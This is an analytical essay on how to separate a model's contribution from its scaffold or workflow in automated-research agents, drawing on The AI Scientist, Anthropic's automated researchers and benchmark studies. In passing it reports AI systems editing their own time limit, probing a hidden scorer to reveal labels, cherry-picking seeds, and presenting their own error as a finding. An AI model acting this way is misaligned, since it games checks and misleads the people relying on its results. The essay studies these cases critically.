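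*Agent Evaluation Reliability* makes the same distinction. It counts a good fit between model and scaffold as signal when the aim is to choose a system, and as error when the aim is to rank models. The size of this error depends on the benchmark. The study's measure of how similarly two scaffolds rank models is 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard but 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, so a model ranking from one scaffold is much less informative on Online-Mind2Web.

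Prediction results also count against the strict version of the third position, which holds that performance belongs only to the pair of model and scaffold. Ge and colleagues' formula, which adds a model's ability to a scaffold's, predicted the results of unseen pairs clearly better than task difficulty alone. If the strict version were true, knowing how the model and the scaffold had each performed in other pairs would not help. The position is right about particular pairs with large interactions, but not in general.

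### Hardly any research workflows

None of the six studies includes a staged research workflow like The AI Scientist's. Most of their scaffolds are agent loops that differ in tools, memory and checks. The study of scientific domains explicitly excludes multi-agent systems and pipelines that plan first and then execute. It presents its scores as results for minimal scaffolds, not as an upper limit on what other scaffolds could achieve.

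Starace's planner-then-executor comes closest to a hard-coded workflow, since its code makes the model finish a plan before it can use any tools. Even this single fixed stage had opposite effects on different models. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its best result on the harder questions, but on the easier ones Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% with it, 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. Each question took an agent a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a workflow that directs experiments for a day.

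The MARS grid is still the most relevant measurement for research agents, but all three of its scaffolds are coded search systems. Nobody has yet published a comparable grid that tests the same models in both a staged research workflow and a plain agent loop, with enough repeats to measure the interaction between model and scaffold.

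## Judging a claim when only one pipeline was run

Papers on automated scientists typically describe one pipeline and report how good its output is, which isn't enough to calculate the scaffold's share of a score. A reader can still learn something from how much output people discarded, what happened when the developers changed the model, and which decisions the model was free to make. The AI Scientist is a good example because its developers published the counts, several of the reviews, and the flaws they found in the generated code.

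### The workshop test

The team behind The AI Scientist submitted three papers by version 2 to a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop collects negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. According to Yamada and colleagues, its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave these ratings out of 10:

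| Subject of the paper | Ratings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to help networks handle new combinations | 6, 7 and 6 | Above the bar |
| How wrong labels affect a classifier's confidence | 3 and 3 in the two published reviews | Rejected |
| Detecting crop pests in photographs | 3 and 7, with a third reviewer asking for a major revision | Rejected |

The first paper's average score of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The team withdrew the paper, as it had agreed to do before the review.

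The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each have an independent 70% chance, at least one is accepted 97% of the time. One acceptance in three therefore doesn't show that the papers matched a typical human submission. The team's researchers judged one of the three good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

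The workshop's reviewers judged the text, which was partly wrong. When the team inspected the code behind the successful paper, it found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The paper also describes the penalty as acting on the network's hidden states (its running memory), but the code applied it to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol. One reviewer repeated this error while recommending acceptance. Another recommended acceptance with a confidence rating of 2 out of 5, which meant they had quite likely missed central parts of the paper. The ratings are good evidence that the system wrote a readable paper about an interesting negative result, but much weaker evidence that the experiment was sound.

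### What people chose before submission

People filtered the output at every stage. In their 2026 paper, Yamada and colleagues count how many candidates the team had at each point. It kept one per paper:

| Final paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong labels | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |

Three submissions came from 161 ideas, 30 attempts and 37 drafts. People first checked whether each idea suited the workshop and whether current models could realistically carry it out. They then dropped attempts with failing code or a design that didn't match the hypothesis. Finally, they checked the drafts for missing citations, broken figures and excess length.

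The 2025 paper describes a somewhat different filter. It mentions about 40 ideas instead of 161, and it says the team chose the best draft for coherence and scientific quality, which is much stronger selection than checking the format. The team also rewrote the prompt to get ideas from applied fields, downloaded the pest photographs by hand and kept only a tenth of them, but the finished paper reports the full 25,126 images.

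Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have written the same three papers among many others. That is a fair defense of their claim that the system can produce such a paper, which is what they set out to test. But it doesn't show how often the system succeeds, or help someone who has to find the good draft among 37. If each of 24 independent drafts had only a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 71% of the time. Drafts from the same experiment share its flaws, so the real benefit of having 24 is probably smaller, but the successful paper did come from the largest group of drafts.

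*ScientistOne* (2026) shows how much selection can raise a score. Its developers produced three papers for each of five tasks, and an automated reviewer accepted six of the 15, or 40%. When they kept only the best paper for each task, the reviewer accepted four of five, or 80%. If each paper had an independent 40% chance of acceptance, at least one of three would be accepted 78% of the time, so selection can explain the whole improvement. On one task, the three runs scored 1, 3 and 8.

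The same reviewer accepted none of 15 papers by The AI Scientist v2, and none of its five best. This suggests that the success rate without selection could be low, but it can't replace the missing rate for the workshop papers, because the tasks and reviewer differed from the workshop's and a rival team reported the result.

### Changing the model inside the pipeline

The most useful evidence about the model comes from a less famous part of the work. Yamada and colleagues ran version 1 with four models on three topics: diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step; small language models; and grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The last three columns give the average score, on a conference scale from 1 to 10, from the team's Automated Reviewer, a language model that follows a conference's reviewing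 guidelines:

| Model | Finished papers, out of 154 ideas | Diffusion | Language models | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 79 | 2.61 | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The workflow is the same in every row, so the differences come from the models. Claude leads Llama by 1.7 to 2.3 points, which is large given that a 4 is roughly good enough for a workshop. The number of finished papers is harder to interpret. GPT-4o often failed because it struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language of the paper template, and DeepSeek Coder often wrote edits that the coding assistant couldn't parse. A workflow that fixed formatting errors better might change both counts even if the models' scientific ability stayed the same. The average scores also leave out every idea that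 never became a paper.

A second comparison covers 11 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4. Scores rose with the models' release dates (p < 0.00001), and papers by the newest models approached the borderline for workshop acceptance. Each model's result rests on either six papers from version 2 or three from version 1. The paper calls the model being swapped the "core model", but it introduces the comparison while discussing which model writes the experiments' code. Version 2 normally gives other jobs to other models, with OpenAI's o3 proposing ideas and GPT-4o checking plots. The trend may therefore mostly reflect better coding.

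The preset probability of repairing a broken program also differed. It was 1.0 in the workshop runs and 0.2 in the model comparison, so the two results come from the same design but not exactly the same scaffold.

Yamada and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with different computing budgets, letting the search try a total of 4, 8, 16 or 32 programs in the last two stages. Scores improved with the budget, so part of any result from this pipeline comes from the number of attempts its designers allowed. Each budget had six papers, and each paper was reviewed five times. The error bars were calculated as if all 30 reviews were separate samples, but repeated reviews of one paper don't show how much papers vary. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the error bars show.

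### Who was the judge?

All of these comparisons depend on the Automated Reviewer. Yamada and colleagues tested it on real ICLR submissions from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training. They compared its errors with those of human committees that had independently judged the same papers in an earlier experiment at another conference, NeurIPS:

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
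|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Second human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, is the same in both rows, but the errors are opposite. The Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that people rejected, so an "accept" from it means little by itself. With its usual prompt, it rated all three workshop papers below the conference bar. With a prompt adjusted for workshops, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers also liked, but picking one paper at random would give the same result one time in three.

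This leniency affects rankings of models less than verdicts on single papers, because the same judge scores every model. But *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a paper without changing its content can change an AI reviewer's score. Newer models could therefore score higher for equally good research just by writing more persuasively.

Agreement among automated reviewers doesn't remove this concern, because two models can share a bias. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, found a correlation of 0.907 between Gemini's and Claude's scores on papers from several research systems. *FARS* (2026) describes another fully automated research system. Human experts rated the system's 140 papers markedly lower than an automated reviewer did, with an average of 3.23 and 11.4% of the papers reaching 6 or more. The automated reviewer gave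 three public papers by The AI Scientist v2 an average of 2.40, and none reached 6. These are probably the workshop submissions, one of which received at least 6 from each of its human reviewers.

### What acceptance shows about planning

The workshop result is about a system that included people. These were the contributions to the three papers:

| Part of the work | Code | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
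| Topic | | | Workshop theme, prompt for applied fields |
| Ideas | Rounds of revision | Wrote all the proposals | Picked three |
| Data | | Loaded standard datasets | Fetched and reduced the pest images |
| Experiments | Four stages in a fixed order, repair rule, limits | Designed and coded each version, picked the best one per stage | Dropped failed or unfaithful attempts |
| Writing | Order of the writing steps | Wrote and revised the text and figures | Picked one draft per paper |
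| Submission | | | Chose what to send |

Some entries are less clear-cut than they look. The supplement to the 2026 paper gives a different rule for ending the tuning stage from the one in the main text. Under the supplement's rule, the program must beat the baseline on measures that the model itself defined after proposing the idea, so the code makes the comparison using a test that the model set. Limits in the code can also be weak. When experiments ran too long, The AI Scientist sometimes tried to edit the time limit instead of speeding up the program.

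Planning a research project means deciding which question to pursue, what to try first, and what to do when a result disappoints. For the workshop papers, people chose the question, and the hard-coded workflow mostly determined what to try first. The model had some freedom in responding to disappointing results within a stage, but it couldn't return to an earlier stage or abandon the idea. The acceptance therefore doesn't show whether the model plans well, because one that plans badly but codes and writes competently could also have produced an accepted paper.

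The published files also make it possible to compare the plan with the finished paper. The proposal for the successful paper listed tests on two standard benchmarks, on machine translation and on turning questions into database queries. The paper reports tests only on synthetic arithmetic problems, and its reviewers asked for the kind of broader testing that the proposal had promised. So the model could write a sensible plan, but the run didn't carry it out. The scaffold may be partly responsible, since its first stage is limited to a minimal prototype and each experiment had an hour at most.

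The rejected papers show the same gap. For the pest paper, the system wrote a program that trained one model on several datasets together, as planned, but it crashed. The search continued from a version that ran without errors but trained a separate model on each dataset, and the paper still called this "multi-dataset training". The paper on wrong labels discusses a correction method that the system coded but never used. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the writing model based its claims on the plans and code it was given. A better model might have avoided these errors, and so might a scaffold that passed on only what had run, but results from one pipeline can't show which change would have been enough.

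After watching the system work, Yamada and colleagues concluded that it lacks strategic judgment, such as knowing whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. They also report that its ideas tend to be similar from run to run. But one of its proposals about grokking closely resembled a study that a human team later published in a journal, though the human team carried out the idea better. These observations are better evidence about the model's ideas, which it was free to choose, than about its ability to direct a project, which the workflow gave it few chances to do.

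### Questions to ask of any such claim

1. How many ideas, runs and drafts were there, and who discarded the rest?
2. Who chose the problem, the data and the starting code?
3. At which points could the model have done something else?
4. Did the developers change the model, the budget or a rule while keeping everything else the same?
5. What did the judge see, and how often does it accept work that other judges reject?
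6. Does the final result match the plan, the code and the logs?
7. Did the developers fix the design before the runs they report?

The first question is the easiest to overlook because a finished paper may show no trace of what was discarded. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit of two research systems, which found that selection after the fact, along with leaked data and misused measures, could remain largely hidden in the final manuscript.

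*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) shows how a single-pipeline study can answer several of these questions. Fujimura gave an ordinary coding agent an instruction document and two sets of specialised instructions, one for finding a question and one for peer review. Fujimura froze the system after a pilot run, then reported that run and the next four, whatever their outcome. All five runs produced a complete paper with no research input from people during the run, and AI reviewers judged the papers at or near workshop level.

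This removes human selection among the outputs, so the result supports a claim about the system's success rate much better than three chosen papers do. But five runs are few, and no human reviewer rated the papers. The result also doesn't show how much of the planning came from the model, because Fujimura's instructions tell the agent to look for problems in other fields, screen its candidates for known failures and get a critique from a different model. Measuring how much those instructions helped would require running the same agent without them.

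### Three verdicts

A reader can sort each claim into one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model did it | The model had a real choice, the logs show what it chose, people didn't select among the results, and the outcome gets worse when a weaker model or a simple rule takes over that choice in the same scaffold |
| The system did it | A count of all the runs, a judge that doesn't belong to the system, and an account of what code and people contributed |
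| Cannot be told | Missing counts, several changes at once or a lack of choices for the model leave more than one explanation open |

The first verdict requires less when the claim is that one model does better than another. It applies if only the model changed and the judge is reliable.

The verdict applies to a single claim rather than a whole paper, and The AI Scientist's publications support all three verdicts. The model explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets better ratings than Llama 3.1 in version 1, provided that the Automated Reviewer isn't just rewarding style. The system as a whole, which here includes the people who picked the ideas and drafts, deserves the credit for producing a paper fit for a workshop. How often it can do so remains unknown. We can't tell from these experiments whether any of The AI Scientist's models could plan a research project.

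Comparisons between complete systems don't separate the model from the workflow, so they can strengthen only the second verdict. Ravideshik and Kejriwal ran four systems on the same 15 proposals. *MLReplicate* (2026) compared several systems, and none averaged more than 2 out of 4 on the quality ratings.

### The Harness Card

Many of these questions would be easier to answer if developers published their scaffold's settings in a standard form. Zhang and colleagues, whose coding experiment found a large scaffold effect, propose such a form and call it the Harness Card. It has seven layers:

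| Layer | What developers disclose | Integration decisions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Software environment, file and network access, limits on time and steps | Budget |
| Tool | Tools and their descriptions, error messages, which errors allow a retry | Repair, in part |
| Context | Size limit, summarising, retrieval, memory | What is passed on |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, delegation, rollback, stopping rule | Order, repair, return and stopping; splitting the task, in part |
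| Observability | Logs, saved states, whether others can audit failures | None, but it makes the others checkable |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, tests, validation of the final answer | Evaluation signal, in part |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, points where a person must approve | None directly |

The card suits a coding agent that works on one solution at a time, and it covers budgets, memory, retries and stopping well. But a research system also keeps many candidates, and the card has no field for the search policy or for the rule that picks the final result. It covers validation, but not who computes the score or on which data. A completed card for The AI Scientist could list every time limit and still omit how the system chooses which experiment to extend.

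It also doesn't record the source of each decision. "Retry policy" could mean a counter in the code, a sentence in the prompt or the model's own judgment. The field for human approval covers people who authorise an action during a run, but not people who choose among finished papers afterwards. Four extra lines would fix most of this: the search policy, the rule for the final choice, the source of each decision (code, prompt, model or person), and the number of outputs produced and discarded at each stage.

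Developers also have to fill in the card completely. Zhang and colleagues list network access among the minimum fields, but their short example for their own full scaffold leaves it out. This matters because an agent with web access may download the answer. Even a perfect card only describes the scaffold, and measuring the scaffold's effect still requires a crossed design.

### Reporting a score honestly

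A report of a single-pipeline result should give the outcome, the count behind it, the source of the main decisions and the limit of the claim. For the workshop test, it could read like this:

Version 2 of The AI Scientist, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code for experiments, produced three papers for a workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions. One received an average rating of 6.33 and would probably have been accepted; the workshop rejected the other two. The models generated the ideas and wrote the code and text, while the hard-coded workflow set the order of the stages, the repair rule and the budgets. People supplied the theme and one dataset, and selected the three papers from 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts. The team didn't measure how often unselected drafts would pass, and it didn't submit papers from any other model or workflow. The result therefore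 shows what this system can produce with human selection, but not how much the workflow contributed or whether the models could have planned the research themselves.

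## Whether a fixed workflow hides weak planning or holds a model back

A fixed workflow like The AI Scientist's may supply planning that the model lacks, repeat planning that the model could do alone, or keep the model from planning better. Comparing the model's scores with and without the workflow can show which of these is happening.

### Three models with the same score

Suppose three models each score 60 in one workflow. A researcher then runs them in an agent loop with the same tools, budget and scorer. All the figures here are invented:

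| Model | What the workflow does | Score in the workflow | Score when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supplies planning the model lacks | 60 | 40 |
| B | Repeats planning the model could do | 60 | 60 |
| C | Blocks better planning | 60 | 75 |

The models look equal in the workflow because they all follow the same plan. Model A's weakness appears only when it has to plan for itself, while the workflow lowers model C's score by 15 points. For the best results, A is better with the workflow, C is better without it, and B can use whichever set-up is cheaper.

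An average can hide a mixture of these cases. For example, a model might score 60 on both routine and unusual tasks in the workflow, but 45 on the routine ones and 75 on the unusual ones when free. With equal numbers of each, its average is 60 either way, so the workflow would seem to make no difference. An unchanged score can also mean that planning hardly matters on the benchmark, which a delete test can check.

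The predictions hold only if removing the fixed workflow gives the model control of planning and changes nothing else. A bare agent loop often lacks other things the workflow provided, such as saved versions or a hidden scorer, and losing those could lower a good planner's score. Moving a model out of the scaffold it was trained in could also lower its score.

*ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes a research agent that keeps these services and still lets the model plan. Whenever a run produces a result, the code saves the whole workspace, including programs, data and trained models, so that the model can return to it later. The code also makes the model reconsider when it replies without calling a tool or its context is nearly full. The model then chooses whether to start from the current workspace or an earlier one, and whether to continue its approach or try another.

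The system won medals in 70.22% of attempts on the full MLE-bench within 24 hours, so a scaffold can leave large decisions to the model and still score very well. A researcher could measure what the model's choices add by comparing this version with one whose code always restores the best workspace.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's work on automated researchers includes a direct, though informal, comparison between a fixed workflow and none. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The measure is the "performance gap recovered":

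PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chat preferences and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours in total and costing about $18,000.

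These agents had no prescribed workflow. During development the team had tried one that made each agent propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run quick tests, train fully, analyze the results and start again, but agents did worse with it. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, the workflow led the agent through planning into full training. Agents without the workflow first designed a small experiment to test the assumption and trained fully only if it held.

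This is the result to expect if the workflow blocked the model's planning, but Wen and colleagues give no scores for the comparison and describe it as "not validated at full scale". This particular workflow may also have been a poor one, and adding a stage for testing assumptions might have removed much of the disadvantage.

Another kind of structure, assigned research directions, helped the same model on the same problem. The team gave nine agents each a different, loosely described direction and compared them with nine that had none. The agents with directions improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. The others soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. So Opus 4.6 seems to have ordered its steps better than the workflow did, but it needed help to spread its efforts across different ideas.

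The help worked only when it was vague. Agents performed much worse when the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of these ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents kept using compute on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have tried something else.

Wen and colleagues also prefer to let the model choose the next idea instead of using a coded evolutionary search. If training fails because of a badly chosen setting, a search guided only by the score may abandon the whole direction, while an agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again. This argument also comes from development runs, for which they published no figures.

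Scoring would have been the riskiest decision for the team to hand over to the agents. The team hid the true labels from the agents and had them submit predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Some agents then changed their answer to a single example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the label. Others trained with many random seeds and kept whichever result happened to score highest.

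Since the agents could submit as often as they liked, the 0.97 probably overstates how good their methods are. The best method carried over to new mathematics and coding data. But when the team applied another top idea to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

### Removing parts from a long-running coding scaffold

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of simplifying a scaffold that builds complete applications over several hours. An earlier version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as it approached its own estimate of its context limit, so the scaffold periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a file of notes. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so the engineer removed the resets.

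The next version had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator built the application one feature at a time, in "sprints". An evaluator clicked through the running program and could reject a sprint. The engineer asked both this scaffold and a single agent, each using Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold's game worked, but its run cost more than 20 times as much.

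A first attempt to cut the scaffold back radically failed to match the original, and the engineer couldn't tell which missing parts were responsible. The engineer then removed one part at a time, by now using Claude Opus 4.6:

| Part | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sprints | Removed; the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them |
| Planner | Kept; without it, the generator started building at once and produced fewer features |
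| Evaluator | Kept, but moved from every sprint to the end of the build |

The evaluator now added little on tasks that Opus 4.6 already did reliably, but it still caught serious gaps in harder work. In a music production program, for example, it found that the record button captured no sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

The planner was also Claude, so the model could write a good specification, but it didn't do so when given only the request. The workflow made it plan first. A model that does badly without a fixed workflow may therefore be able to plan but not do so unprompted. Running the free version twice, with and without a sentence telling the model to write a specification first, would help distinguish this from an inability to plan.

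This evidence is limited because the engineer judged the applications by using them and doesn't report repeated runs or scores. The new model also came out while the engineer was simplifying the workflow. The account doesn't include a run of Opus 4.5 with the planner and evaluator but without sprints, so the older model may not have needed the sprints either.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls the old context resets "dead weight" and warns that such leftovers can limit performance. It gives no measurement for the resets, but it does for another hard-coded rule, used in many scaffolds, that puts the full output of every tool into the model's context. On BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find information on the web, letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter those outputs raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. The rule apparently kept the model from making a better choice about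 what to put in its context, although the new code tool may also have helped in other ways.

The same guide compares how well successive models summarise their own history when the context fills up. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp however large its budget for summarising. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of that rise must come from better searching, but Sonnet 4.5's unchanged score suggests that the older model gained nothing from being left to manage its own context, which newer models could use to their advantage.

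### Do better models need less built-in structure?

Anthropic's examples support the idea that the choice of scaffold matters less for newer models, and so does a rough comparison of public scores on SWE-bench Verified. The spread between scaffolds was about 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

Higher scores leave less room for differences, but that alone can't explain such a large change. If a model solves 40% of the issues in one scaffold and 60% in another, its odds of success are 2.25 times as high in the second. For a model that solves around 80%, the same odds ratio would give scores of about 73% and 86%, a spread of 13 points.

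A better explanation may be that the scaffolds also changed, because developers learned from one another and stopped submitting designs that worked badly. Later scaffolds could then produce similar scores even if newer models were just as sensitive to bad scaffolds as older ones. Testing this would require running the old and new models in the same set of scaffolds.

Other figures for the same benchmark show no such convergence. Zhang and colleagues cite independent tests in which changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On a smaller version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the issues with SWE-agent and 34% with a generalist scaffold. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so a recent model can still do badly in an unsuitable scaffold.

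Controlled comparisons also give the claim little support. In the MARS grid, the more structured system's lead over AIDE didn't shrink with the newer Gemini model. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but that prediction failed for Claude Opus 4.7. The amount of compute matters too. Even with the same model, AIRA2's agent loops lost part of their advantage over fixed operators as runs grew longer.

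Zhang and colleagues reject the claim on principle, because they regard recovery from errors as a property of the scaffold. They add that as models improved, the developers of Claude Code redesigned parts of its scaffold instead of removing them. This is a good argument against expecting scaffolds to disappear, but it doesn't show that every part keeps its value. The context resets are a counterexample.

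Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly use interactive environments to train the model itself to plan, use tools, check work and recover from errors. This could make some parts of a fixed workflow unnecessary, since a newer model might need fewer instructions for steps it has already practised. The model would be more independent on work similar to its training, but this might not extend to unfamiliar kinds of projects.

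These results are consistent if better models make only some parts of a scaffold unnecessary. Resets and sprints made up for a weakness in particular models, so a better model can work without them. A hidden scorer, saved workspaces or several parallel attempts provide information and resources that no model can produce through more reasoning. The MARS search and AIRA2's hidden evaluation mostly belong to this second group. That would explain why Anthropic could remove parts of its scaffold while coded search kept its lead on MLE-bench, but nobody has tested this directly.

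Removing specialised tools can also help. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, which raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to two.

### AIDE on tasks without a single score

A workflow can also limit a system when it was designed for a different kind of task. AIDE relies on a single score, which suits Kaggle competitions but not jobs with nothing to maximise, such as connecting a training script to a logging service.

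Padigela, Shah and Juyal (2025), in *ML-Dev-Bench*, tested AIDE on 30 everyday machine-learning jobs, such as preparing data, fixing crashes and modifying an existing model. Many of these require particular files as output. AIDE treats such files as by-products and leaves them in its own working folder, so the researchers had to collect them from there before grading. They also ran OpenHands and a simple ReAct loop with command-line and file tools:

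| Scaffold | Model | Tasks solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 5 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 5 |
| ReAct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 |

The gap between AIDE's 5 and OpenHands's 15 can't be attributed to the workflow alone, because they used different models. With GPT-4o, AIDE and ReAct solved the same number of tasks, and ReAct solved nine more with a different model.

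The two GPT-4o agents shared three successes. ReAct also connected the logging service and completed a task with large training logs, while AIDE fixed an extra shape error and correctly handled a request for a dataset that didn't exist. With so few tasks and no repeated runs, these differences could easily be luck.

On MLE-bench, GPT-4o had won about twice as many medals with AIDE as with OpenHands. In the present experiment, AIDE had no advantage over a basic loop, so its search seems to help only with the kind of work it was designed for. Even that is uncertain, because every agent failed all six tasks where the goal was a better score, which should have suited AIDE best. The experiment shows that a workflow can lose its benefit on unfamiliar work, but not that it made GPT-4o worse. It also used models from 2024 and early 2025, which were much weaker than current ones.

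### Planning without a workflow in late 2026

Recent tests suggest that current models don't yet do well reliably on open research when they work without a fixed workflow. If fixed workflows were mostly holding them back, they should do well without one. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

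Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the standard on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ considerably in less structured work.

An earlier round in October is an example of weak planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of correcting the limit.

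A simple coded rule could have caught that error, for instance by stopping the analysis when more than a few per cent of the answers are missing. A rule could also force a second attempt, as AIDE's loop does. A rule that picks out the most important finding is harder to imagine. Hong and colleagues don't describe the scaffold in their summary or compare it with a workflow, so their results show weaknesses in planning but not which ones more structure would fix.

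Two other tests support the same conclusion. InnovationEval requires a model to discover a new training technique. Owen and Bye report that the best attempts achieved 15% of the gain from the human-made method, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, frontier agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

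Unlike these agents, Anthropic's automated researchers succeeded, partly because people had designed a reliable score for them to improve. They could use the score to decide which result to trust, when an idea had failed and whether to continue. An agent on an open project has to judge these things for itself.

A score isn't sufficient, though, since InnovationEval also measures performance gains. Anthropic's agents could succeed by refining known methods, whereas InnovationEval requires something as good as a new method. In an August 2026 follow-up by Anthropic, Claude worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, one at a time, by searching the literature, proposing methods, training and testing. It closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents mostly started from methods already favoured in the literature and improved them over many rounds. For sycophancy,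 the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposals used the same published technique.

So a fixed workflow is more likely to hold a model back when the goal is measurable and known methods can reach it. On open questions, current models still make planning errors that a workflow or a person might prevent.

### When a model writes the workflow

The model's planning is harder to separate from the designers' planning when a model designs the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues mention several systems that automate scaffold design. ADAS searches over agent designs, and Meta-Harness searches for better scaffold code by testing successive versions. Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) revises a coding agent's scaffold, and it raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model. AHE changed the model's context, tools and logs as well as the scheduling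 of steps, so its changes included integration decisions.

Zhang and colleagues call AHE's gains "double-digit", but they list an increase of 7.3 points, or 10.5% of the starting score. They also list 76.4% for Meta-Harness on the same benchmark without naming the model, so the two systems can't be ranked. They report that AHE's scaffolds also work with models from other families, which suggests that the search found more than tricks for GPT-5.4. As with scaffolds that people tune on a benchmark, we can only learn how much of the gain is general by testing on new tasks.

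Who supplied the integration in such a system? The answer differs between three levels:

| Level | Typical decisions | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| One run on a task | Which file to open, what code to write | The model doing the task |
| The scaffold | What stays in the context, when to retry, when to stop | The model that designed the scaffold, before the run |
| The search for a scaffold | The benchmark, the score, the budget, what may change, which version to keep | People, through the search code they wrote |

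During a run, a retry rule is hard-coded whether a person or a model wrote it. If a model proposed the rule, credit for the design belongs partly to that model and partly to the people whose search tested and kept it. The initial scaffold also matters, since AHE added its 7.3 points to a version that already scored 69.7%.

Researchers can measure the designer's share with the same kinds of experiment as before. They can keep the search the same and either put a weaker model in the designer's role or replace the designer with random edits, allowing the same number of trials. If random edits reach nearly the same score, the improvement came mostly from the search, which tries many versions and keeps the best. If the score drops sharply, the improvement came from the designer's understanding of the failures.

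A good result would still be evidence of a particular kind of planning. The designer improves a general procedure over many scored trials, whereas a researcher on a new project may get only one attempt and no score. For forecasts of automation, however, a model that can write workflows removes one reason to keep human staff, because it could replace a fixed workflow with a new one when the research changes. It would also need a way to judge workflows for the new kind of research, which people currently provide. Wen and colleagues similarly expect, based on their own experiments, that the main bottleneck in alignment research will move from proposing and testing ideas to designing the evaluations.
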